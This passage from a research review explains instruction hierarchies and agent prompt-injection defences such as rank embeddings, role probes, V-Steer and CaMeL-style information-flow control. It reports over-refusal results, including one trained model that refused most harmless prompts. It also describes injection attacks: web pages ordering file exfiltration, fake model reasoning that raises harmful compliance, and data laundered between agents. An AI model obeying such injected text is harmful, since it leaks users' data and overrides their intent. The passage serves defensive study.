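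Other methods build the source into the way a model represents words. A language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Normally, the word "choose" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the manager or from Osko. *Instructional segment embedding*, which Tong Wu and colleagues developed, adds a second list of numbers that depends on the token's rank:

final embedding = token embedding + rank embedding

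The model learns the rank embeddings during training. They give every word on Osko's page, including "Choose", a slightly different representation in tool output than in a user message, so the model no longer has to rely on a marker several thousand words earlier.

ASIDE, by Egor Zverev and colleagues (2025), achieves a similar separation by rotating the embeddings of data tokens but not those of instruction tokens. Rotation preserves the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, so words in the data keep the same relationships to one another, but each word's embedding points in a different direction than it would in an instruction.

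These signals are only as reliable as the software that assigns them. In Bolliger and Jäger's system, the rank embedding depends on the markers around the text. If a harness labels Osko's page as a user message, every word on it gets the user's embedding.

### Five levels instead of three or four

Real applications often have more than four sources of instructions. Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama 3.1 8B on a hierarchy with five levels, numbered from the top:

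- Level 0: the platform's policies
- Level 1: the developer's instructions
- Level 2: the settings for an individual user
- Level 3: the user's message
- Level 4: data and tool output

Any two of the five levels can conflict, which makes ten possible pairs. Suppose the manager's saved settings allow orders of up to €5,000, but the operator's limit is €3,500. The operator's limit is at level 1 and the settings are at level 2, so the €3,500 limit should prevail. A hierarchy that puts both in a single "system" level can't settle this conflict by rank.

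Most training methods count every violation as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger wanted the model to learn most from the worst ones, such as a web page overriding the platform's safety policy. They modified direct preference optimization, which normally reduces the loss

−log σ(β·Δr)

Here Δr is how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the better and the worse answer, β is a constant (0.1 in their experiments), and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap widens. Their version subtracts an offset, δ:

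−log σ(β·Δr − δ)

With a larger offset, the model needs a wider gap to reach the same loss. If level i is the one that should prevail and level j is the one that conflicts with it, the offset is

δ = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

The first bracket is the distance between the two levels. The second gives extra weight to violations of high-ranking instructions. The offset is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 when a web page conflicts with the platform's policies, but only 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 when it conflicts with the user's message. A conflict between Osko's page and the manager's request therefore gets the smallest offset of all ten pairs. This weighting makes sense if the worry is catastrophic misuse, but it is less helpful to a company buying lamps.

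The researchers compared this offset with a simpler one that uses only the distance, and with no offset. They tested each model on conflicts with level markers, on the same conflicts rewritten as plain text without markers, and on harmless prompts whose levels were compatible.

| Model | Obeys the higher level, with markers | Obeys the higher level, plain text | Refuses harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
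| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 24.5% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| No offset | 81.4% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| Offset for distance | 71.9% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| Offset for distance and rank | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |
| Offset for distance, no rank embeddings | 67.7% | 81.0% | 57.6% |
| Offset for distance, trained on three levels | 77.8% | 78.0% | 7.4% |

The full offset gave the best result with markers and led to about half as many needless refusals as training without an offset. The improvement over the original model, from 24.5% to 83.8%, overstates the effect of training, because the original model had never seen the markers and gave an empty reply to about half of the marked conflicts. A fairer baseline is the original model's result in plain text, where it already obeyed the higher level 66% of the time.

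The plain-text column is also a reason to doubt how much the markers contribute. Without them, the best model still obeyed the higher level 79.3% of the time, only 4.5 points less than with them. The model with the simpler offset did better without markers. These models must often have inferred a text's rank from its wording or position.

Conflicts between neighbouring levels were the hardest. The best model resolved 97.5% of conflicts correctly when the levels were four apart, but 71.9% when they were adjacent. A model trained on three levels, with the platform, developer and individual settings combined into one, had a higher average with markers than the five-level model that used the same offset. But it was right only 51.1% of the time when the developer's instructions conflicted with a user's settings, because its training had never distinguished them.

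Without the rank embeddings, the model obeyed the higher level almost as often, but it refused 57.6% of harmless prompts, up from 2.4%. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that it could still detect the markers around a passage but couldn't connect the passage to a level, so it learned to refuse anything that looked structured. It did especially badly when tool output conflicted with the user's message, scoring lower than the untrained model. This is useful evidence for rank embeddings, although their main benefit was to reduce unnecessary refusals.

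These results come from one small model, with one training run per version, so differences of two or three points between versions may be due to chance. The researchers also didn't test attacks designed to defeat their method, or agents that take actions such as placing orders.

### Ranking sources without naming them

These methods add signals that identify a text's rank or channel, not its author's name or prestige. In the five-level system, the pages from the marketplace, Tarnlight and Osko all get level 4. The hierarchy would work just as well if a harness renamed the shops "Offer 1", "Offer 2" and "Offer 3", so this part of security doesn't conflict with hiding names from a judge.

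It also means that a hierarchy doesn't reduce deference bias, because a preference for the marketplace isn't an instruction, and the marketplace's page and Tarnlight's have the same rank.

A hierarchy needs to identify sources more precisely when authority is delegated. If the manager delegates authority to one company page, the agent has to tell that page from all the others. OpenAI also asks its models to trust an instruction file in the project a coding agent is working on more than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and to give a random web page no trust at all. A model needs to know where these texts came from to tell them apart, but it still doesn't need to know whether their authors are famous.

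A high-ranking instruction can also be unfair. Bolliger and Jäger warn that operators could use a hierarchy to put commercial interests ahead of users, for example by making a model avoid mentioning a product's flaws. If the operator told the purchasing agent always to buy from the marketplace, perhaps because of a referral fee, a well-trained agent would comply even if the manager asked for the cheapest offer.

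Hierarchies help least when agents work as equals. OpenAI gives a model's own earlier messages no authority, so the purchasing agent can use its notes when deciding but doesn't have to obey them. The second agent has no level of its own, so the authority of its assessment depends on whether the harness passes it on as tool output or as a user message. Bolliger and Jäger acknowledge that their five levels may not suit systems of peer agents, since trust between peers doesn't follow a clear order.

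## Do models act on source labels or on how a text sounds?

Role tags mark the source of each text, but a model could also guess the source from the writing. Users ask for things, web pages describe things, and a model's own reasoning has a recognisable style. In ordinary conversations the tag and the style indicate the same source, so a model can do well by relying on either. In a prompt injection they indicate different sources, because part of a web page reads like a user's request.

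In research presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ye and colleagues looked inside models to compare the effects of source labels and writing style. Style mattered more in the models they examined.

### Measuring the role a model perceives

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from a model's internal numbers for a token, in this case the role of the text. If the probe were trained on real conversations, we couldn't tell whether it had learned to detect tags or style, because user messages have user tags and also sound like users.

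Ye and colleagues therefore took ordinary passages of web text and put each one inside five different tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only the difference that the tags made. If h_t is the model's internal representation of token t, the probe gives

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

The probe uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that a token belongs to a user's message. It does the same for each of the other roles.

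The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations, starting with a short exchange about gardening. With the correct tags, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's messages and the final answers scored 5% or less. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

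The same thing happened when four open models were tested on user messages from 200 other conversations. The researchers changed the tags on these messages from user to tool, as if the words had come from a web page. The messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output. If the models had relied on the tags, the messages would have scored as tool output.

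Dietrich's experiments showed that style can reveal an author whose name is hidden. In the gardening conversation, style outweighed a label that was still in place. Removing the tags or adding wrong ones had almost no effect on the model.

For system messages, position was the strongest cue. The later a token came in the context, the less it registered as system text, and inserting system tags made no difference. This may explain an earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. A model could give less weight to an operator's spending limit if the limit came near the end of a long system prompt.

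The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may differ. A linear probe finds only information that a model stores in a simple form, so it may miss other ways that a model represents the tag. A probe can also show how a model represents a text without showing that this representation affects what the model does.

### From confusion to obedience

To test the effect on behaviour, Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a private file and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a command to send the file to an outside server. They wrote 212 versions of the text around the command but kept the command itself the same. Over 1,000 attempts, they compared the command's Userness with whether the agent obeyed.

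The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Some versions claimed that the command came from the user, and this alone could raise Userness, even though anyone who writes a web page can make that claim. Among these versions, attacks still succeeded more often when Userness was higher.

That is a correlation, and a version that sounds more like a user might also be more persuasive for other reasons. A second experiment gives better evidence that style is the cause. It used text that imitated the model's own reasoning and argued for carrying out a harmful request. Under standard attacks, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests. With the imitated reasoning, three GPT-5 models complied 17% to 52% of the time, and the other three complied more than 80% of the time.

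When the researchers rewrote the same argument in a different style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd reasons worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. This suggests that the models weren't assessing the text as a stranger's argument. In the probes, the imitation scored 79% as the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the real reasoning.

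Here the model fails to separate self from other, which is one of the four facts about a source. A model has to trust its own reasoning to use it, so it gives the same trust to outside text that passes for that reasoning. In the lamp order, a page that passed for the agent's own reasoning could affect the choice of supplier without giving the agent any instruction.

The near-zero figures for standard attacks came from OpenAI's own model cards, the documents companies publish about a model's abilities and risks. The figures were correct for the attacks OpenAI had tested but a poor guide to what a new attack could do.

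### How often models respect the ranking

Models did very poorly in early tests of the hierarchy. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested six models on pairs of simple instructions that no single reply could satisfy. The system message might ask for at least ten sentences, while the user asked for a blog post of fewer than five. The models were Qwen 7B, two Llama models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

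When given only one of the two instructions, the models complied 75% to 91% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, they followed the system message 10% to 46% of the time, on average. Telling the models to always follow the system message helped some of them, but the best result was only 64%. The models rarely mentioned the conflict, and they had biases that could override either source. For example, all six favored lowercase over capital letters.

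Those models are now old, and newer ones do much better. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) reports results for 32 model configurations. The benchmark, by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, has 2,323 scenarios in which either the system message conflicts with the user or an instruction in tool output conflicts with the user's task. Some scenarios take place in a simulated shop, where the instruction is in a product description, much like Osko's line.

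On average, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user's task over tool output 69.6% of the time. The table shows seven of the models. Its last two columns give separate results for instructions in tool output that only change the form of the reply, such as its language, and for those meant to expose private information.

| Model | System over user | User over tool output | Resists changes to format | Resists disclosure |
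|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 38.0% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 11.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 49.8% | 80.3% |

A model can handle one kind of conflict well and the other badly. Grok 4.20 nearly always upheld the system message against a user but followed conflicting tool output in more than a third of cases. The tool-output result matters more for an agent that reads many web pages. Open-weight models also did much worse here than closed ones, at 55.5% compared with 79.3%.

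A warning in the system prompt that tool output may contain malicious instructions helped some models a lot. Grok 4.20 resisted instructions in tool output 31% of the time with no warning and 89% of the time with a detailed one. Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5% either way.

These rates probably overstate how safe the best models are. The scenarios follow fixed templates, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works. In some scenarios, a refusal can also count as success even if the agent never finishes the user's task. But GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer their companies' newest models, and their successors may do better.

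### Does training teach models to perceive sources?

A model can resist Osko's line either by perceiving that the line came from a web page, which has no authority, or by recognising it as the sort of thing attackers write. Ye and colleagues call these *role perception* and *attack memorization*, and conclude that current defences rely on attack memorization.

A model that acts on source labels should resist types of attack it has never seen, while a model that recognises attacks by how they sound needs new training for each type. The second model also has to treat a request the same way whoever makes it. If it has learned that requests to upload a file are dangerous, it may refuse them even from its own user, who is entitled to make them.

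A single attack success rate can't separate the two, but several other tests could:

| Test | A model that perceives sources | A model that recognises attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A new type of attack in tool output | Resists it | Often obeys it |
| A harmless but unauthorised instruction in tool output | Ignores it | Often follows it |
| A request that looks dangerous but really comes from the user | Carries it out, if the rules allow | Often refuses |
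| Probes applied to user-like text in tool output | Register it as tool output | Still register it as user text |

The evidence supports both answers. Guo and colleagues trained a model on simple rules, and its resistance to prompt injection also improved, so it must have learned more than a list of known injections.

The results from McCauley and colleagues suggest that models respond more to how an instruction sounds than to where it came from, at least for the average model. An instruction on a web page to change the reply's language has no more authority than one to leak a customer's details, so a model that ignored both because of their source would resist each about equally often. The models resisted disclosure 80% of the time but changes to format only 50% of the time.

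The models may instead have identified the source and followed the instruction because it was harmless. OpenAI's rules sometimes allow this when the user would probably approve. But the users in these tests hadn't asked for a reply in another language, so it's hard to see why a model that had identified the source would respond as if they wanted one.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the main exception. It resisted every instruction in tool output in all five runs, including the harmless ones about format. A model that identifies the source of its input would behave this way. But Opus 4.6 could also have learned to resist anything in tool output that resembles the benchmark's templates, and the test can't rule this out.

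Training can also improve a model's behaviour without making it depend on tags. For example, Bolliger and Jäger's best model worked almost as well without its markers. It must have used other cues, which an attacker can imitate.

The most direct test would be to run the role probes on one model before and after hierarchy training. If training teaches the model to perceive roles correctly, user-like text in tool output should stop registering as user text. If attacks succeed less often but the probe scores stay the same, the model has learned to recognise attacks. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to evaluate defences this way. Using the probes requires access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders can run the test only on open models. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to run it on GPT and Claude themselves.

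The claim that current defences rely on memorization seems too strong as a general statement until someone runs that test on a leading model. It fits the four models the researchers probed and the six they attacked, but it is harder to reconcile with the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Correcting the balance inside the model

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a different approach, V-Steer, which changes how much each text influences the reply without retraining the model.

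It works on the model's *attention heads*, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. A head's output is a weighted sum,

o = Σ α_t · v_t

where v_t is the information it takes from token t and α_t is the weight it gives that token. V-Steer multiplies some of these terms by a factor m_t:

o = Σ α_t · m_t · v_t

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt once and stores the values v_t.
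2. For each head, the software calculates how much the higher-ranking and the lower-ranking instruction contribute to the most likely next token.
3. In heads where the lower-ranking instruction contributes more, the software multiplies the values of the higher-ranking text by 3.5 and those of the lower-ranking text by 0.25. All other text keeps a factor of 1.
4. The model writes its reply from the altered values.

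Zeng and colleagues tried this on the conflicts from *Control Illusion* with three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The share of replies that followed the system message rose from less than 18% to between 70% and 92%. Stating in the prompt that the system message must always prevail never raised that share above 32%, and it hardly changed which heads favoured the user's text.

On one version of the test, steering the heads that the method selected raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 7% to 84%. Steering a random half of all heads gave 59%, and steering only the unselected heads gave 5%. The selected heads therefore seem to be where the model gives priority to the user's instruction.

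V-Steer uses software to select which text to strengthen, based on the role markers or the known position of each instruction, so it doesn't teach the model to recognize sources. But its results show that these models could follow the system's instruction and failed mostly because they gave it too little weight. The results also suggest that a source label can be more effective when software acts on it directly than when the model just receives it as another token.

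The method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The simplest version, which strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, reduced the score from 66.1% to 57.6%. This is unsurprising, since the user's message contains the question. With a gentler setting, the score fell only to 64.2%, and the model followed the system message 61% of the time.

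There is also no good evidence yet that V-Steer stops prompt injection. On a second benchmark's tests with instructions in tool output, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero with or without V-Steer, and 11% with V-Steer and a prompt explaining the ranking. However, the model scored zero on these tests even when the instructions didn't conflict, so it may have been too weak at using tools for the tests to show much about V-Steer.

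### Authority that exists only in the text

A text can also claim authority that it doesn't have. Osko's page might say that a senior manager has approved its offer, or that most purchasing departments recommend it. If this makes the agent more likely to choose Osko, the page has exploited a deference bias to get its instruction followed, which is a problem for both fairness and security.

Geng and colleagues tested three such claims with the same conflicting instructions as before, but put both in a single user message, so neither had a higher rank. The message attributed the two instructions to a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. The table shows how often models followed the instruction attributed to the source of higher standing, excluding replies that followed neither. The first column gives the result for real rank.

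| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

In every row, the figure for invoked authority is higher than the figure for real rank. Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues influence models more than the system and user roles do, perhaps because models learn about bosses and experts from vast amounts of ordinary text and about role tags only later.

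The comparison is somewhat unclear. The researchers swapped both the order of the two instructions and who gave which, so a model that ignored the labels should score about 50%. By that standard, the CEO label hardly influenced Qwen, and Claude sided with the intern about twice as often as with the CEO. Only the majority label had a clear effect on all three models. The low figures for real rank could also be due to the user's message coming last and containing the task. The researchers did not test whether a user who invokes the CEO can override a genuine system message, which is what a security team would most want to know.

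The effect of the majority label, and of all three labels on GPT-4o mini, is still worrying, because most of these instructions were about things like capital letters and sentence counts, and a *Nature* paper has no special authority over how many sentences a blog post should have. The CEO label is a little different, since an employee would sensibly follow the CEO's wishes over an intern's, but only after checking that they were really the CEO's.

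Zeng and colleagues repeated these tests with Llama and Qwen models, again with every claim inside one user message. Before steering, the models followed the source of higher standing in 31% to 61% of all replies, this time including replies that followed neither instruction. V-Steer, which strengthened the intern's instruction and weakened the CEO's, reduced this to between 8% and 23%. The researchers present this as less bias, but a fair result would be no preference, and with figures this low the models probably now favoured the intern.

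Other research suggests that the wording of a claim matters a great deal. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found only a 6% asymmetry between two agents working together when one was described as having better credentials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The asymmetry rose to 35% when the prompt named a senior and a junior and said whose judgement took precedence. The paper's explanation is that models treat a statement about precedence as an instruction and a doctorate only as information.

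If that is right, models that appear to defer to status are sometimes obeying a sentence about status. Such sentences are dangerous in tool output, because anyone who writes a page can easily include one stating whose judgement takes precedence.

*Belief in Authority* (2026) studied agents that evaluate answers together, and found that experts and admired figures had more influence than agents with a formal position, such as a judge or manager. Much of this influence came from the authority figures keeping their own opinions, rather than from ordinary agents giving way. A group can therefore move towards the opinion of its "expert" even if no agent is especially deferential.

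The role an agent plays can also affect whether it behaves safely. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports on a July 2026 study in which six models played pairs such as a principal and a teacher, or a manager and an employee. The agents in junior roles were easier to persuade and more likely to comply with harmful requests, although some effects were subtle. These ranks were fictional and unrelated to the instruction hierarchy.

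*Who is In Charge?*, a workshop paper on the same conflicts, warns that attackers could use claims of authority to get past a system's safeguards. Masking names only partly protects against this. A harness can remove a shop's name or the words "*Nature*" and "CEO", but finding every phrase that implies high standing or wide agreement is much harder.

### Does rank make a claim more believable?

Hierarchy training is supposed to affect only whose instructions a model follows, but it might also affect whose claims the model believes. A model that learns to give system messages more weight might also rely more on the factual claims in them.

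Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) report a finding in *Position is Power* that would fit this. They told six commercial models which of 50 groups the user belonged to, such as a religion or an ethnicity, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models then described various groups and decided how to allocate resources in 40 scenarios.

In every model, the descriptions were more biased when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. In the allocation tasks, the system prompt could also shift the models' rankings further from those they gave with no information about the user. Users normally can't see the system prompt, so someone treated worse would have no way to find out why.

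The information was a fact about the user, not an instruction, so an instruction hierarchy gives no reason to treat it differently in the two places. Models may give more weight to everything in a high-ranking message, or the system prompt may affect the whole conversation because it comes first. Neumann and colleagues compared positions in the prompt rather than models with and without hierarchy training, so their results can't show whether that training causes the difference.

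A better test would put the same false claim in a system message, a user message and tool output, and compare one model's answers before and after hierarchy training. If the training made the model more credulous towards its operators, it would give more wrong answers after training when the claim was in the system message, but not when it was in tool output. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a similar design for a related question. It adds a statement supporting a wrong answer to factual questions that a model otherwise answers correctly, and varies who is said to have made the statement.

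Training can make models treat marked text as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes such training for models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Even after training, the source label alone didn't determine whether the models acted on a false fact. They acted on false facts more often when these were written in a narrative style, and the most outrageous ones were hard to instil. The paper makes no claim about whether models believe facts about their own situation, because a model might act on such a fact only to go along with what it was told.

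An accurate tag can also make a claim look better supported than it is. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes an agent that reads an unfinished conversation, guesses that a customer has the enterprise plan, and saves the guess in its memory. Four days later, in a new session, the agent looks up the customer and gets the guess back as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp. The guess now looks like a database entry, although nobody has checked it. In the lamp case, the purchasing agent's first impression of a supplier could return in the same way on the next order.

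The tag itself can also be wrong, because harnesses sometimes give a text a higher rank when they forward it. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in six coding agents. A model that follows its tags perfectly would then obey instructions from a stranger.

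## Can a system enforce source rules without the model judging the source?

Osko's page can imitate a manager's writing style, but it can't change the fact that the harness fetched it from the web. If ordinary software in the harness records that fact and checks the record before each action, it can block a payment even when the model misjudges the source. This is called *information-flow control*. Unlike marking text for the model, it doesn't depend on the model noticing the label.

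On public tests, this kind of enforcement stops nearly every attempt to command an agent through a web page or an email. But the agent finishes fewer tasks, and a supplier can still lie to it.

### Permissions and labels

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in the folder holding its company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*: it holds authority from one party, takes requests from another, and has no way to determine which authority a request should draw on.

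Under his remedy, users must give the compiler a *capability* for any file they want it to write to. A capability is a token that both names the file and grants access to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no token for it, so the compiler doesn't have to decide whether to trust the user.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. A web page gets an agent to misuse its legitimate right to use its tools. Here the confusion is about what the user wanted, because the request to fetch a page and the instructions inside the page reach the model together. In the paper's tests with a small model, controls outside the model, such as a list of permitted web domains, worked considerably better than defences in the prompt.

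A rule about actions often depends on where the data came from, including data that the agent computed from other data. *Integrity labels* keep track of this. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, build on Dorothy Denning's 1976 work on the subject. In the simplest version, every value is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a value made from two others gets the worse of their labels. With ⊔ for "combined with":

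T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

Mixing data can therefore lower trust but never raise it, as in Kenneth Biba's rule about low-integrity data. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written a value, so a text that combines the manager's words with Osko's gets the label {manager, Osko}. Secrecy labels list who may read a value, and a combination of two values may go only to people on both lists.

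An ordinary agent gets little use out of these labels. All its text sits in one context, and the software can't tell which words influenced the model's next action, so it has to assume that all of them did. After the agent reads a single web page, every later action counts as untrusted. The purchasing agent couldn't order anything once it had read the offers.

### A planner that never reads and a reader that never acts

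In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern as a way around this. A reader model processes untrusted text but has no tools, and a separate planner model, which is never given that text, decides what to do.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed the pattern into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Going by the descriptions in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, and by Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, it works like this:

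1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't yet seen any web page or email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from a text, such as a price, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a record of where it came from. Anything the program computes from that value inherits the record.
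5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects these records and allows or blocks the call.

The first three steps protect the plan, because a web page can't add a line to a program that the planner has already written. They don't protect the values the program uses. If the program says to pay the account listed on a supplier's page, an attacker can redirect the payment just by changing the account number on that page. The last two steps address this risk.

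Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, is less rigid. Its planner works one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns data with a worse label than the current context, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask the reader a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then the context takes on the worse label and the software may refuse later actions.

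### The lamp payment, value by value

Suppose the company uses such a system, and an attacker has altered Tarnlight's page so that it lists the attacker's bank account. The harness fetches the three pages, replaces the shops' names and addresses with "Offer 1", "Offer 2" and "Offer 3", and holds the only record of which label belongs to which shop. The reader extracts a price, a delivery date and an account number from each page without being told whose page it is. The program picks the cheapest offer that will arrive in time, which is Offer 3.

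| Value | Origin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit, €3,500 | The operator's rules | T |
| Quantity, 60 | The manager's request | T |
| Price per lamp, €49 | The page for Offer 3 | U |
| Total, €2,940 | Quantity × price | T ⊔ U = U |
| Account number on the page | The page for Offer 3 | U |
| The choice of Offer 3 | A comparison of the three pages | U |

Costa and colleagues describe a policy for messages in which the recipient must be trusted but the text need not be. The company could use a similar policy for payments, requiring the payee's account to be labelled trusted (T) but allowing the amount to come from a web page if it is within the limit.

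When the lamps have arrived and the program tries to pay the account listed on the page, the software blocks the payment because the payee is marked U. Neither model has to notice anything wrong with the account number, and the reader has never seen Tarnlight's name.

The program should instead take the account number from the company's own supplier register. Strictly speaking, even that fails, because the program chose Offer 3, and so which entry to look up, based on prices on web pages. The result of the look-up therefore inherits the prices' U, even though the register is trusted.

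Costa and colleagues address this by recording how much information a value can carry. Free text can hold an instruction or an account number, but a choice between three listed offers can't, so a policy may accept such a choice as if it were trusted. The harness then translates "Offer 3" back into Tarnlight and pays the account in the register. The researchers left this feature out of their tests, so its effect in practice is less certain than that of the basic checks.

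### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most of these systems are tested on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, along with malicious instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

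| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Labels and checks alone stopped every attack but made the agent nearly useless in Slack. Hiding untrusted text in variables restored some of that usefulness. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with checks completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of this loss is intended, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. A better model also helped, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES without checks came within about 6% of an ordinary agent.

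The zero result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. The researchers labelled as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark targets, but a company would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where attacks will come from.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 67% of them with its policies off and 37.5% with them on, but there are only 16 banking tasks, so these rates could be off by more than 20 points. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only one attack in 240 succeeded even with them off, so most of the protection came from the split between planner and reader. Garby and colleagues counted 144 combinations of task and attack, and in 97 of them the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the task.

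CaMeL is also slow and uses many tokens. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it completed 38% of harmless tasks, compared with 58% for an unprotected agent. Under attack, the average task took 165 seconds instead of 11 and used about 127,000 input tokens instead of 12,000. With Llama 3.3 70B, it used about four times as many input tokens as the unprotected agent.

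Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks, without any policies. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can try something else when it gets an unexpected result, but CaMeL can only follow paths that its planner set out in advance.

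### Where labels get lost

A label offers no protection once the software loses track of it, which is most likely to happen when data passes between two agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

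The agent that read the database was safe because its planner never saw the entry, and the agent in charge was safe too. But it pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. The second agent in the lamp case would do this if it copied Osko's line into its assessment. They also prove that any team of this kind is exposed if it uses a tool that returns untrusted data and its agents can freely put the results into their requests.

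The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it can use but can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on tool output, and the variables keep their labels when they move to the next agent.

Multi-CaMeL was tested on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL, 0.5% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 3.2 percentage points more than giving each agent its own CaMeL did.

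The strongest models hardly needed CaMeL to pass the test. Without it, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But the test used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have broken every frontier model they tried. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore depends more on its guarantee, which also covers future attacks, than on measured success rates.

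That guarantee depends on the code that tracks the labels, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and then changes it to "no" if an untrusted page contains the word "no". CaMeL marks the flag as untrusted only if the program makes the change. If the flag stays "yes", CaMeL still treats it as trusted, even though the page's content determined its value. CaMeL also treated untrusted values as trusted after a program had inserted them into a longer string.

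Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language whose label tracking they proved correct in Lean, a proof checker. Their agent, Randori, tests its program in a simulated environment before running it for real, so it can fix errors without touching untrusted data. Its planner can also declare in advance that the program may rely on a particular untrusted value, for example when the user asks the agent to pay a bill. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on, though Randori enforces only some of those policies.

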